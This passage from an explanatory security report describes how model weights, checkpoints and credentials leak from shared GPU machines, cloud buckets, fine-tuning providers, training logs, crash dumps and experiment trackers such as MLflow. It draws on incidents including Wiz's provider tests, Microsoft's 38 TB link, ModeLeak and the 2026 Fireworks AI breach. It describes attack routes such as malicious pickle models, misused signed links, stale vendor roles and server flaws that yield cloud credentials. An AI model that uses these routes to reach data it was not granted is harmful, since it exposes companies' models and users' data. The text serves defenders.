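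The flaws matter most for services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) warns that one malicious container could compromise other users' data and models on the same machine. If only one small team uses a cluster, an outsider would first have to get a container onto it.

Operators can repair each flaw by updating the toolkit. The 2025 flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and the one published on 1 July 2026 affected versions up to 1.19.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the corrected version and offers no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards, so operators can't just change a setting and delay the update. When training runs last for months, they may have to take machines out of service in turn, or update them when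 a failure stops the run.

Updates do not protect against new errors of this kind, and the same type returned after two years. Wiz recommends against relying on containers as the only barrier between tenants. If each tenant's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an intruder who escapes a container gains root in that virtual machine but not on the physical host. This requires more setup, and the operator still has to keep each tenant's storage credentials out of other tenants' virtual machines.

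### Wiz's tests of three providers in 2024

Wiz had already shown that weak isolation could expose models on commercial services. Its researchers tested Hugging Face; Replicate, which runs models for customers; and SAP AI Core, SAP's service for building and running AI. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that they gained access to sensitive customer data on all three.

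The researchers uploaded malicious models, escaped from their own containers and moved into other parts of the service. Uploading a model can be enough to start such an attack because some file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code as well as weights, and the provider runs that code when it loads the file. At Hugging Face, the researchers reached other customers' data and models. Wiz's Hillai Ben-Sasson told TechTarget that across the tests they had accessed "millions of confidential AI artifacts", including models, datasets and code.

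All three providers worked with Wiz and repaired the weaknesses it reported. TechTarget doesn't describe the individual repairs, but Wiz urged providers to strengthen the isolation between customers and limit how far an intruder could move within a service. The tests are now two years old, so they are weak evidence of the providers' current security. They also don't show whether anyone else had used the same routes before Wiz reported them. They are still evidence that a customer can lose a model when a provider's internal barriers fail, even if the customer set its own permissions correctly.

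### What a finished job leaves behind

Isolating running jobs from each other does not protect data left on a machine when one job ends and another tenant takes over. In the example of a 70-billion-weight model on eight machines, a job that writes its shards to local disks can leave 122.5 GB on each.

Most schedulers can run a clean-up script after every job. The script may not run if the machine crashes, which is also when a team is most likely to need the job's files for recovery. It is safer to reserve the machine for the same tenant until the job recovers or the team gives up on it. The scheduler then cleans the disk and checks that it is clean before assigning the machine to another tenant.

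A job's leftover data can also stay in main memory. Linux has a shared-memory folder, usually `/dev/shm`, through which processes on the same machine exchange data. Files there remain after the process that created them ends, until someone deletes them or the machine restarts. This lets a training process that crashes and restarts reload its shard without reading from disk. Ordinary file permissions control access to these files.

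By default, Docker gives each container a private shared-memory area of 64 MB. This is too small for many training jobs, so users often give the container access to the host's shared memory instead. Raising the limit on the private area also solves the problem, without letting jobs see one another's files.

GPU memory is harder for an administrator to inspect. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals. It let a program read values that another user's program had left in local memory, a small, fast working area inside the GPU. They found it in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not in those they tested from NVIDIA, Intel or Arm.

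An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time a program ran on the GPU. A language model runs many such programs to answer one question, and a model with 7 billion weights leaked about 181 MB per question, enough to reconstruct its answer to another user. This did not demonstrate weight theft. The 16-bit weights of such a model take up 14 GB, and the leaked data was a mixture of whatever values the last program had been using.

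Local memory can also hold pieces of weights while the GPU multiplies them, so an attacker whose program runs for a long time might collect some, but Sorensen and Khlaaf did not attempt this. Clearing local memory between different users' programs fixes the flaw, and the affected manufacturers released or planned updates. Most large training clusters use NVIDIA GPUs, for which this flaw is not a concern. Operators with other hardware should either check the manufacturer's notice before letting tenants share a GPU, or give each tenant whole GPUs and reset them between jobs.

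A renter can also lose contact with a machine that still holds a checkpoint. In *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained twenty small models on rented consumer GPUs and lost access to a machine that held one final checkpoint. Earlier in the project, the provider account ran out of money, which froze all the machines until he resumed the runs from saved states.

Marincat reports that a checkpoint was lost, not leaked. It contained an adapter and some connecting weights for a public model, about 4.32 million parameters in all, or 17 MB in 32-bit form. He published the other nineteen checkpoints, so a stranger who found the missing one would have gained almost nothing. A company that lost a checkpoint of a private model this way would have a more serious problem, because it could neither delete the copy nor check whether the provider had wiped the disk before renting the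 machine to someone else.

### Copies in other machines' memory

Some recovery systems keep copies of a model in the memory of other machines because reading them back is much faster than fetching a checkpoint from storage. GEMINI, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call a leading system of this kind, uses spare network capacity to send checkpoints to other machines in the training cluster.

These copies let an intruder get more of the model from each machine. If every machine in the eight-machine example also stores the previous machine's shard, each holds 25% of the training state instead of 12.5%, or 245 GB, including 35 GB of 16-bit weights. An intruder could then get the complete model from every second machine, so four machines would be enough instead of eight.

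Recovery software may also have a reason to keep the copies for some time. Wang's SCOUT system uses GEMINI's in-memory checkpoints when tests show that the numbers are sound, and otherwise returns to an older verified checkpoint. Clearing memory straight after a crash would erase copies that recovery may need. The scheduler therefore has to wait until the job ends for good or a machine leaves it, and then clear the memory before giving that machine to another tenant.

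CHECKMATE, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, sends gradients to separate shadow machines, which keep copies of the weights and optimizer state outside the group of GPU machines. One shadow machine could keep up with the training of a model with 6.7 billion weights. At 12 bytes per weight for the master weights and Adam's two moments, the complete current state of that model would take up about 80 GB on an ordinary machine without GPUs.

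Larger models need more shadow machines, and each holds a smaller share. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate 166,000 machine-hours for training Llama 3 405B, or about 128 shadow machines over 54 days, each holding roughly 38 GB. This adds less exposure than it might seem, because the shadow machines would add only one copy of the model. According to Wang, the run already had 128 copies, each split across 128 GPUs on 16 machines.

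The greater risk is that administrators treat the shadow machines as ordinary support servers, with more users and looser rules than the GPU machines. The shadow machines should have the same isolated network, short list of authorised accounts and clean-up as the GPU machines. The network switches need similar care because their configuration in CHECKMATE determines which machines receive the gradients. With GEMINI, the operator should also restrict a job's copies to machines reserved for the same tenant, since a peer chosen from the whole cluster could be running another tenant's containers.

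## Cloud buckets, access keys and fine-tuning providers

A cloud bucket is usually reachable from any machine on the internet, so anyone with the right credential can download a checkpoint from it. The owner has to control who holds credentials and what each one gives access to. Using a fine-tuning provider makes this harder because the provider needs credentials too.

### What a bucket policy grants

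A bucket policy is a list of rules, each specifying who may do what to which files, sometimes with a condition such as a range of network addresses. Suppose Mara keeps her models in a bucket called `models` and wants a colleague's evaluation job to read the folder `run7`. The right rule specifies that job's identity, the read action and the path `models/run7/*`, but small shortcuts in writing it can grant much broader access.

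| Shortcut | What Mara may have wanted | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| `*` as the reader | Easy access for her team | Anyone on the internet can read |
| "All authenticated users" | Everyone in the company | Anyone with an account at that cloud company can read |
| `models/*` as the path | The files of one run | Access to every run, including future ones |
| Another company's whole account | One program at a supplier | Access for anyone that supplier's administrators choose |
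| Write permission as well as read | Letting the job save its scores | Replacing or deleting checkpoints |

In Amazon's cloud, a request from the same account as the bucket succeeds if either the bucket policy or the requester's own permissions allow it, unless another rule explicitly forbids it. Even if Mara's bucket policy has no mistakes, a data-cleaning program with permission to read every bucket in the account can still read her model. To find out who can open a checkpoint, she has to check both the bucket policy and the permissions of the users and programs in the account.

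Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023. The change did not affect existing buckets, just as a stricter umask on a cluster does not affect existing files. It also does not stop people who hold a valid credential.

### Roles, keys and signed links

A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. Cloud machines often have a role attached, and any program on the machine can normally obtain the role's temporary credentials. If four jobs with different needs share a GPU machine, the role has to cover all four, so each job also gets the permissions of the other three.

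People can also gain a role's permissions by starting jobs under it. A student who can't open a bucket directly may still be able to read it by submitting training jobs that run under a role with read access. Administrators who list only the people with direct access will miss this student.

A long-lived access key is a pair of text strings that works until someone deactivates it. It carries the permissions of the account it belongs to and works from any machine unless the owner has restricted its use. These keys are convenient for runs that last months because nobody has to renew them, but the owner can't tell how many copies exist. If Mara put a key into a job's settings in March, anyone who finds it in November can still use it, whereas a short-lived credential would have expired.

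A signed link is a web address that contains a cryptographic signature. Anyone who has the link can do what it permits, without an account, until it expires. Each of Amazon's signed links covers one action on one file and lasts at most seven days. A checkpoint from 64 processes has at least 64 optimizer files, so sharing it this way takes at least 64 links. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, also lets users sign a single link for a whole container (Azure's name for a bucket) or a whole storage account, with any expiry date. This is far more convenient for sharing a checkpoint, but the link also gives access to everything else in that container or account.

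### Microsoft's 38 TB link

In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a signed link for downloading the files from Azure. They meant to share only the models, but the link covered the whole storage account, which held another 38 TB of private data. Wiz disclosed the exposure in September 2023.

The private data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft said the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. For comparison, 38 TB would hold about 39 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model.

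The link also gave anyone who had it full control, so they could have deleted or overwritten files. Wiz pointed out that this endangered everyone who used the public models, because the files were in a format that can contain code and an attacker could have replaced a model with a malicious version. Wiz reported no sign that this had happened.

The storage account was private, so a search for public buckets would not have flagged it. Azure users sign account-wide links on their own computers with the account's secret key, and Azure keeps no list of these links, so administrators could not have looked this one up there. The link was originally due to expire in October 2021, but the researchers extended it to October 2051. Microsoft's own scanner found the link on GitHub, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm.

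Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, after it had been exposed for almost three years. The owner of an account-wide link can cancel it only by replacing the account key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. An owner with dozens of working links may therefore hesitate to replace the key.

A read-only link to one container, valid for a week, would have exposed only the models. A separate storage account for public files is safer, because even a misconfigured link to it can't expose private files. Separation doesn't prevent tampering with the public files, so write access to that account also needs strict limits.

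### Fine-tuning jobs with too many permissions

In a managed fine-tuning service, each job runs under its own identity, which needs permission to read the customer's data and save the result. If the cloud company gives that identity broad permissions so that every possible job will work, anyone who can start a job also gets those permissions.

In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published ModeLeak, its research on Google's Vertex AI service for training and running models. The team found that custom training jobs ran under an identity that Google had set up for the service. This identity could read and write all the storage buckets in a customer's project, as well as its database tables. A user who was allowed to run a job but not to open those buckets could therefore reach them through the job.

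In a test project, Unit 42 also deployed a model containing hidden code, which let the researchers copy the project's other fine-tuned models, including the adapters. A developer who tried out a model from an untrustworthy source could have let an attacker copy all of the project's private models.

Google fixed both flaws after Unit 42 reported them. ModeLeak was a research demonstration involving models within one customer's project, so it doesn't show that one company could have taken another's models. But large companies often put many teams in one project, and those teams may not be meant to see one another's models.

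Customers can limit the same problem on any service by giving each job its own identity with only the permissions it needs. A typical fine-tuning job only has to read one base model and one dataset and write to one output folder, so giving it access to other models exposes them for no benefit. Keeping experiments in a separate project also helps, because a model with hidden code can then reach only other experiments.

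### The Fireworks AI breach

The breach at Fireworks AI began inside the provider's own systems, where customers can't set the permissions. On 6 October 2026, the company found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's two public bulletins. According to the first, the intruder had reached environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts) for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored access keys and tokens in these variables. Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (requests to running models and the models' answers).

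A second intrusion came through an outside cloud provider that hosted research and development machines for Fireworks. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the intruder used the provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program on them. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected this the same day and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

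| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds the misuse of its credentials |
| 7 October | Fireworks begins to notify customers, and an intruder reads Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and notifies Uber |
| 23 October | The outside cloud provider has a security incident |
| 24 October | The intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines |
| 29 October | An attacker puts a tampered extension into Cursor's marketplace |
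| 2 November | Fireworks notifies Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks adds datasets and incomplete models to the list of affected data |

The last of these dates was already 10 November in Taiwan, which explains the later date in 林's report.

News reports describe the exposed weights differently. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg article, quotes the November bulletin as saying that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. David and 林 mention incomplete model weights, and 杨 mentions unfinished weights and parts of datasets. The Russian business magazine Инк lists model weights and datasets without saying that the weights were incomplete.

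"Incomplete" could mean that training had not finished or that the intruder reached only some of a model's files. A checkpoint from an unfinished run can be a working model, but a few of the files may be useless unless the base model is public. To judge how serious the exposure was, affected customers would need Fireworks to tell them which files were involved.

It is also unclear when the intruder reached the models. Claims Journal ties the datasets and incomplete models to the early October intrusion. Citing a person familiar with the matter, it ties the 24 October intrusion to tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. 林 and 杨 say that the second widened the damage, but they don't link the weights to either intrusion. If Claims Journal is right, the intruder had already used the October credentials to reach models when Fireworks published its first bulletin, and Fireworks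 had not yet found the evidence.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the data as stolen. The quoted parts of the bulletin use the more cautious word "impact", which could mean that someone read the data or copied it.

The intruders also obtained customers' billing records and the names, descriptions and creation dates of their resources. A competitor who sees a descriptive name can learn what a company is building, even if the model stays private. Fireworks attributed the early October intrusion to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. As of mid-November, it had not explained how the group first got its credentials.

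Fireworks responded by replacing credentials and service accounts, removing excess privileges and closing network paths. It also suspended customers' dataset uploads and downloads, and moved training jobs from one of its products to an environment with additional network and storage protection, according to 杨. Unit 42, the team behind ModeLeak, carried out the forensic investigation.

Customers were relying on the protections described in Fireworks AI's *data security*, which promises fine-grained access controls in all environments, the least privilege necessary, and private networks for customers' workloads. If the company found excess privileges to remove in October, it had not fully kept to the principle of least privilege. Customers also could not easily have known that some of their data was on development machines at another cloud company.

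### Customers' keys in the provider's hands

Fireworks also lets customers fine-tune from their own cloud storage. This keeps the main copy of a dataset in the customer's account, under the customer's policy and logs, but Fireworks still needs a credential to read it. Uber and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, both lost data through access they had given to Fireworks.

Uber had built a cloud environment for the provider Fireworks to use. David reports that on 7 October an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' data there, and that Uber's alerts did not go off. An alert that looks for unknown users would not detect such access. Da Costa writes in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor* that Uber cut the connection on 9 October, when Fireworks notified it, and determined on 13 October that the intruder had accessed personal data. Инк reports that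 nearly 150,000 drivers were to be notified.

The intruder read Uber's data a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it. A provider can replace its own passwords within hours, but a key a customer has issued usually works until the customer deactivates it. If the provider takes three days to tell the customer, an intruder can usually keep using the key during that time.

Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only key to a shared bucket. The attacker obtained this key from Fireworks, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, in which the company accepts that the incident also involved data it had stored and shared itself. The bucket held records of coding sessions, some of which contained users' credentials, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The attacker used these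 credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found another credential, which allowed changes to Cursor's extension marketplace.

On 29 October, the attacker placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there. It stayed up for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Cursor deactivated the key and moved its model traffic away from Fireworks. Read-only access had led to write access elsewhere because the readable files contained credentials. A bucket of checkpoints poses the same risk if it also holds job settings that contain keys.

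The Fireworks AI hack exposed transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks notified Notion, which makes workplace software, on 2 November, and that both companies at first believed only synthetic test data was affected. By 8 November they knew the files included real conversations. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most could not be linked to a particular account.

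All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all. None of the three has reported losing model weights.

### The attacks on AI platforms in autumn 2026

Fireworks was one of many targets. In the Wiz post *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine platforms that had disclosed incidents in October. By early November, the total had reached at least 14, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Most of these platforms host applications or help people write code. The following are the ones that train models or supply GPUs.

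| Provider | Service | Incident | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Running and fine-tuning models | 6 October and later | Secrets, datasets and incomplete models affected |
| Andromeda | GPU clusters | 9 October | The company called it part of an industry-wide attack |
| Lightning AI | Training platform | 15 October | The company blamed access to credentials |
| Brev, owned by NVIDIA | GPU machines for developers | 4–20 October | Keys to customers' virtual machines possibly exposed |
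| RunPod | GPU rental | Unconfirmed | Reports on social media only |

According to a Tom's Hardware report that Read and McCarthy link to, the investigation found no evidence of misuse in Brev's case. During a training run, anyone with a key to a customer's virtual machine could log in and copy whatever the machine stored.

Read and McCarthy found no single flaw behind the attacks, and the evidence did not support blaming one group for all of them. The companies named different causes, including stolen credentials, an old system and a weakness in the servers that build software. Public reports agree that the attackers were looking for stored environment variables, especially keys to AI models, so they could run models at someone else's expense or resell the access.

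Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft. For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Heavy use of the first key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours, about 90% of them successful. The second key was restricted, but after a week it turned up in what looked like a resale operation and was used for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful. Infobae puts the combined cost at over $100,000 at list prices.

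Other companies lost more. According to Greig, the security firm Mandiant saw organisations incur fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day, and some incur up to $1 million in total before they revoked the access.

Most of the reported losses that autumn were therefore credentials and computing charges, not weights. Among the platforms on Wiz's list, only Fireworks is known to have reported access to customers' models. These reports probably undercount stolen weights somewhat, because a victim of stolen computing receives a bill, while a company may not notice that someone has copied its checkpoint. But the attackers' behaviour also suggests that most of the losses were not weights. They tested and resold access to models that anyone can pay to use, which brings in money at once and doesn't require a buyer for a stolen file.

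Some of the same environment variables could still give access to stored checkpoints, because training jobs often receive their bucket credentials as environment variables. Northflank, one of the affected platforms, told customers to assume that all their variables were compromised and to replace every credential. Replacing credentials within three days would have avoided nearly all of the charges on the keys that Read and McCarthy followed. Companies have much less time to replace a leaked bucket key, because at one gigabit per second, copying the 140 GB of 16-bit weights in a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 19 minutes, and copying a 17 MB adapter takes less than a second.

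Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the known exposure from the July 2026 intrusion at the company as a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

### Roles that nobody uses any more

A supplier's access to a customer's buckets can outlast the business relationship. Qubole, a data-processing platform, works inside its customers' Amazon accounts. When signing up, each customer creates a role and adds a rule that lets Qubole's account assume it. Qubole receives temporary credentials whenever it needs to act in the customer's account. This design is safer than Cursor's because the customer never hands over a long-lived key.

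It still depends on the security of the supplier's account. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used credentials from an account associated with Qubole to take on roles at several customers. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) found in *Trusted by Default* that in most of the environments they examined, the intruder's requests were the only ones from the supplier's account that month. Those customers had probably stopped using the service, or that part of it, but nobody had removed the role.

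The rule on such a role usually requires an external ID, a code that the supplier must include in each request. The code keeps the supplier from mistakenly acting on one customer's account at another customer's request. It does not protect against someone inside the supplier's systems, where the codes are stored. Every request that Morrow and colleagues attributed to the intruder included an external ID, and all of them succeeded.

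The intruder read from whatever buckets a role could access and sometimes downloaded entire buckets in one session. Morrow and colleagues did not see the intruder search for particular kinds of data. They do not mention model weights, but an intruder who takes everything would also take any checkpoints in the bucket. If a role had covered only the folder the supplier needed, the intruder could have copied only that folder.

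Some victims may never learn which files they lost. Amazon's standard activity log records that someone took on a role and listed the buckets, but not which files they read. Customers have to turn on file-level logging separately and pay extra for it. The cost should be modest for a bucket of checkpoints, because it holds relatively few, very large files.

Unused roles are easier to find, because the standard log does record when an outside account last assumed one. An administrator can look for roles that trust another company's account and have had no requests in the past 90 days. The results might include a role still needed by a supplier that works only once a quarter, so it is sensible to block each role for a few weeks and check whether anything stops working before deleting it.

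## Logs, experiment trackers and crash dumps

A log or similar record can leak a model by including some of its weights, their storage location, or a key to that location. Training jobs often copy their settings into a log, including the kind of environment variables that intruders were looking for in autumn 2026, and more people usually read the log than the checkpoints.

### One training log, line by line

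Suppose Mara fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 64 GPUs. In this invented log, X's stand for the secrets.

| Log line | What it gives a reader |
|---|---|
| `09:14:02 mara@gpu-03 train.py run7.yaml --token XXXX` | A working token for Mara's account at a model-hosting company |
| `09:14:05 AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=XXXX AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=XXXX` | Both halves of a bucket key |
| `09:14:31 base=open-70b layers=80 processes=64` | The public model that could fill the gaps in a partial leak |
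| `10:12:32 step=400 loss=1.831 lr=1e-5 grad_norm=0.42` | Progress, and the learning rate |
| `10:13:58 step=410 loss=1.829 tokens/s/GPU=952 TFLOPs/GPU=400` | The speed of the run |
| `10:15:20 saved /scratch/mara/run7/step_410 (980 GB)` | The checkpoint's path and size |
| `10:41:07 copied to bucket models, run7/step_410` | The location of a second copy |
| `10:41:09 evaluation link, valid 7 days: XXXX` | One file, without an account, for a week |
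| `11:19:52 NaN in layer 31, tensors in /tmp/debug_871.pt` | The path of a file with weights in it |
| `11:24:55 process 12 aborted, dump in run7/core.48113` | The path of a copy of the program's memory |

The token, the bucket key and the signed link each give access without any further mistake by Mara. The token may also give access to models unrelated to this run. The paths are useless without permission to open them, but they save someone with the bucket key from searching.

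The speed figures reveal the batch size and the number of weights. Steps 400 and 410 are 86 seconds apart, or 8.6 seconds per step. At 952 tokens per second on each of 64 GPUs, the batch size is about 524,000 tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so dividing each GPU's 400 trillion calculations per second by 6 × 952 gives about 70 billion weights. The 980 GB checkpoint gives the same answer at 14 bytes per weight. The size of Mara's model is already known because its base is public, but a company training its own model may not want to publish that number.

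On most Linux systems, any account can see the commands other users are running, including their arguments, so the token in the first line was exposed before the log existed. Environment variables are safer because normally only the same user and root can read them, but they lose that protection when the program prints them.

With a umask of 022, every account that can reach the log file can read it. A tracker may also upload the text, and Mara may paste the last hundred lines into a chat or a public bug report when she asks for help with the crash.

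### Crash dumps and debugging files

When a program crashes, Linux can save a copy of the program's main memory, called a core dump, to help engineers find the cause. Serious faults, such as invalid memory accesses, and deliberate aborts can trigger a dump, while an ordinary Python error only prints a message. PyTorch's communication software can abort a process that has waited too long for the others, so a fault in one process may lead to dumps from many.

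If all 64 of Mara's processes aborted during a save, while each had a copy of its 15.3 GB shard in main memory, the dumps in `run7` could contain a second copy of the complete training state. Whether a dump includes the copied shard depends on how the software reserved the memory. Between saves, main memory may hold few weights, unless the run keeps its optimizer state there throughout to free GPU memory, which DeepSpeed allows. An ordinary dump doesn't include GPU memory, but NVIDIA's software can dump it too if a user turns that on.

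A crash dump has no list of files, so finding the weights in it takes skill. It also contains the process's environment variables, which are easier to find because they are short, readable text. If the key to the storage bucket is among them, an attacker could get it even from a dump that contains few weights.

Linux normally creates a crash dump with permissions of 600, so other accounts can't read it. The danger comes from sharing it. Engineers may need help from the hardware supplier or the maintainers of the library that failed, and attaching the dump to a support request may send them part of the model.

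Debugging files get the default permissions. When a calculation produces an invalid number, engineers commonly save the affected layer's weights, its gradients and the batch that caused the fault. Each of the model's 80 layers takes up about 1.75 GB in 16-bit form. A script that saves every layer writes the whole model to disk, possibly in `/tmp` with 644 permissions. The saved batch also contains the original training examples, so an attacker would not need to reconstruct them from gradients.

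### Where trackers put their files

An experiment tracker lets a team compare runs on one web page. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* explains that MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, keeps settings and measurements in a database and output files in a folder or cloud bucket. These output files, which it calls artifacts, can include model weights. By default, researchers send and fetch them through the MLflow server, which uses its own storage credentials. Researchers therefore don't need a bucket key on their laptops, but everyone with access to the server can reach the files it serves unless the team adds further controls.

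A team can instead let each researcher connect to the bucket directly. MLflow's developers concede that this might not be good practice for controlling access. Switching back affects only new experiments. Old ones keep their original storage location, so their users still need bucket credentials.

MLflow, TensorBoard and Weights & Biases are common experiment trackers, and their defaults differ considerably. TensorBoard displays files that training software writes to a folder. Weights & Biases is a commercial service that customers can also run on their own servers.

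| | MLflow | TensorBoard | Weights & Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output files | Server's disk, or a bucket | A folder | The company's cloud, or a customer's server |
| Connections from other machines | Off by default | Off by default | On, as an online service |
| Login | Optional | None built in | Required for private projects |
| Who can see a project | Every user, by default | Whoever can open the page | Usually the team |
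| Automatic upload | Depends on the training code | None | Settings and printed output |

Weights & Biases also records the command that started a run, so a token passed as an argument can end up on the project page. Uploading model files usually requires a separate setting. In Hugging Face's training library, for example, `WANDB_LOG_MODEL` is off by default, but setting it to `checkpoint` uploads each checkpoint folder as the run saves it, including any optimizer files. A researcher who wants a backup can turn this on with one line, and access to that copy then depends on the tracker's permissions instead of the cluster's.

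MLflow's defaults protect someone working alone on one machine. To share the server, a team has to open it to other machines, which does not turn on a login. Since version 3.5.0, the server has also checked the host name in each request, which blocks some attacks through a user's browser. The check accepts private network addresses by default, according to MLflow's security guide, and is unavailable with two older types of server. It doesn't identify the user, so any colleague on the office network can still get in. The developers recommend adding a login and encryption through a separate web server or a private network.

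MLflow has its own login, but even when it is turned on, every user can read every experiment by default. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* states that the software doesn't limit login attempts and can store a user's password unencrypted in their home folder. The document also gives the default administrator password and advises changing it.

That password led to a dispute over who is responsible for an unsafe default. Gopinath (2026), in *The Password Was “password1234”. It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose*, reports that MLflow's maintainers rejected his critical rating because an administrator would have to turn on the login and then ignore the instruction to change the password. Gopinath replied that an attacker would still need no privileges. The maintainers agreed to add a startup warning, which arrived in version 3.12.0. A server that won't start until the password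 is changed would be safer for a team with private models on it, since a warning helps only if someone reads it.

Deleting a run from MLflow doesn't delete its files. MLflow keeps them so that users can restore the run, until an administrator runs a separate clean-up command, `mlflow gc`. If Mara's run uploaded ten full checkpoints, 9.8 TB could remain in the bucket after the run disappeared from her list.

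An old record can also point to a storage bucket that has since been deleted. Amazon's bucket names are unique across all its customers, so an outsider may be able to create a new bucket with the deleted bucket's name. MLflow would then send new model files to the outsider without detecting the change of owner. An optional setting prevents this by checking that the bucket still belongs to the expected account.

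### Flaws in MLflow

Several flaws let users bypass permissions that a team had set correctly. NIST's *CVE-2026-33866 Detail* (2026) describes one in versions up to 3.10.1, where a missing permission check on one download route let users download saved model files from experiments they had no permission to open. Action1's *CVE-2026-69148* describes a similar flaw, fixed in version 3.15.0, that let a logged-in user retrieve files from another user's artifact folder. Either flaw could have exposed a complete model to a colleague, though neither notice reports a theft.

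Other MLflow flaws weakened the login or let users change models. Vulners' *CVE-2026-2652* records that in versions up to 3.9.0, some parts of the server stayed open even with the login turned on. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes missing checks that let users overwrite other people's model files, so a colleague who loaded a tampered model could run an attacker's code. Zero Day Initiative (2026), which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, reported that a mistake in handling file paths let an attacker run code on the server without logging in, with the access of the account that runs MLflow. MLflow has issued an update.

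Attackers stole cloud credentials through a flaw in MLflow from August 2026. MLflow can send a test message to a web address, and an outsider could misuse this function to make the server contact internal services and return their replies. On a cloud machine, one of those services provides temporary credentials for the machine's role. Arghire reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers began using the flaw within hours of it receiving an official number, and that they also took other secrets. The function required no login on a standard server, but outsiders could reach it only if the team had opened the server to them.

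MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and traces it to a safety check that examined only the first address and not any later redirects. Version 3.15.0 fixes it. None of the reports mentions stolen weights, but a tracking server that keeps its files in a bucket needs credentials for that bucket, so attackers could have used the stolen role to access every model the server stored. Updating the software doesn't cancel credentials attackers already have, so administrators also have to replace any long-lived keys the server could reach.

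The security company Pentest-Tools lists two more flaws from October. One let attackers read arbitrary files in versions 3.10.0 to 3.16.1, according to *MLflow 3.10.0-3.16.1*. The other again let outsiders send requests through the server without logging in, and was fixed in version 3.17.0, according to *MLflow &lt;3.17.0*. A team that last updated in August would have been exposed again within three months. Since new flaws are likely, a tracking server shouldn't be reachable from the internet even when up to date.

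### Exposed tools, keys and logs

In 2025, Charan Akiri, a security engineer at Reddit, found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, some at large technology companies. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* quotes him as saying that the exposed data can include models, training data and settings. Weights may therefore have been exposed, but the article gives no count of servers that held them and describes no case of someone copying them.

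A later search by Censys covered more kinds of software, 43 tools in all, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. It found over 294,000 addresses with publicly accessible AI tools in early 2026, up from 183,000 in October 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Many of these tools run or connect to models rather than track training, and an address can answer a scan while still requiring a login. Exposure is growing, but these figures can't be converted into a number of exposed checkpoints.

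The evidence about keys in program code is stronger. For Wiz's *Exposure Report*, researchers searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for secrets from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Besides each company's main page, they searched the personal pages of employees and contributors, old versions of files, automated job logs, and deleted forks (copies of a project). They reported verified leaks at 65% of the companies, though that figure appears to exclude a few with no presence on GitHub. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy as the researchers.

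One unnamed company left a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, which gave anyone who found it access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz doesn't report that anyone, including its own researchers, downloaded the weights. Employees' Weights & Biases keys at the same company exposed the training data of many private models. Wiz sells security software and has an interest in alarming results, but it also reports a company with 60 public projects and no leaked secrets, which suggests that good habits can prevent the problem.

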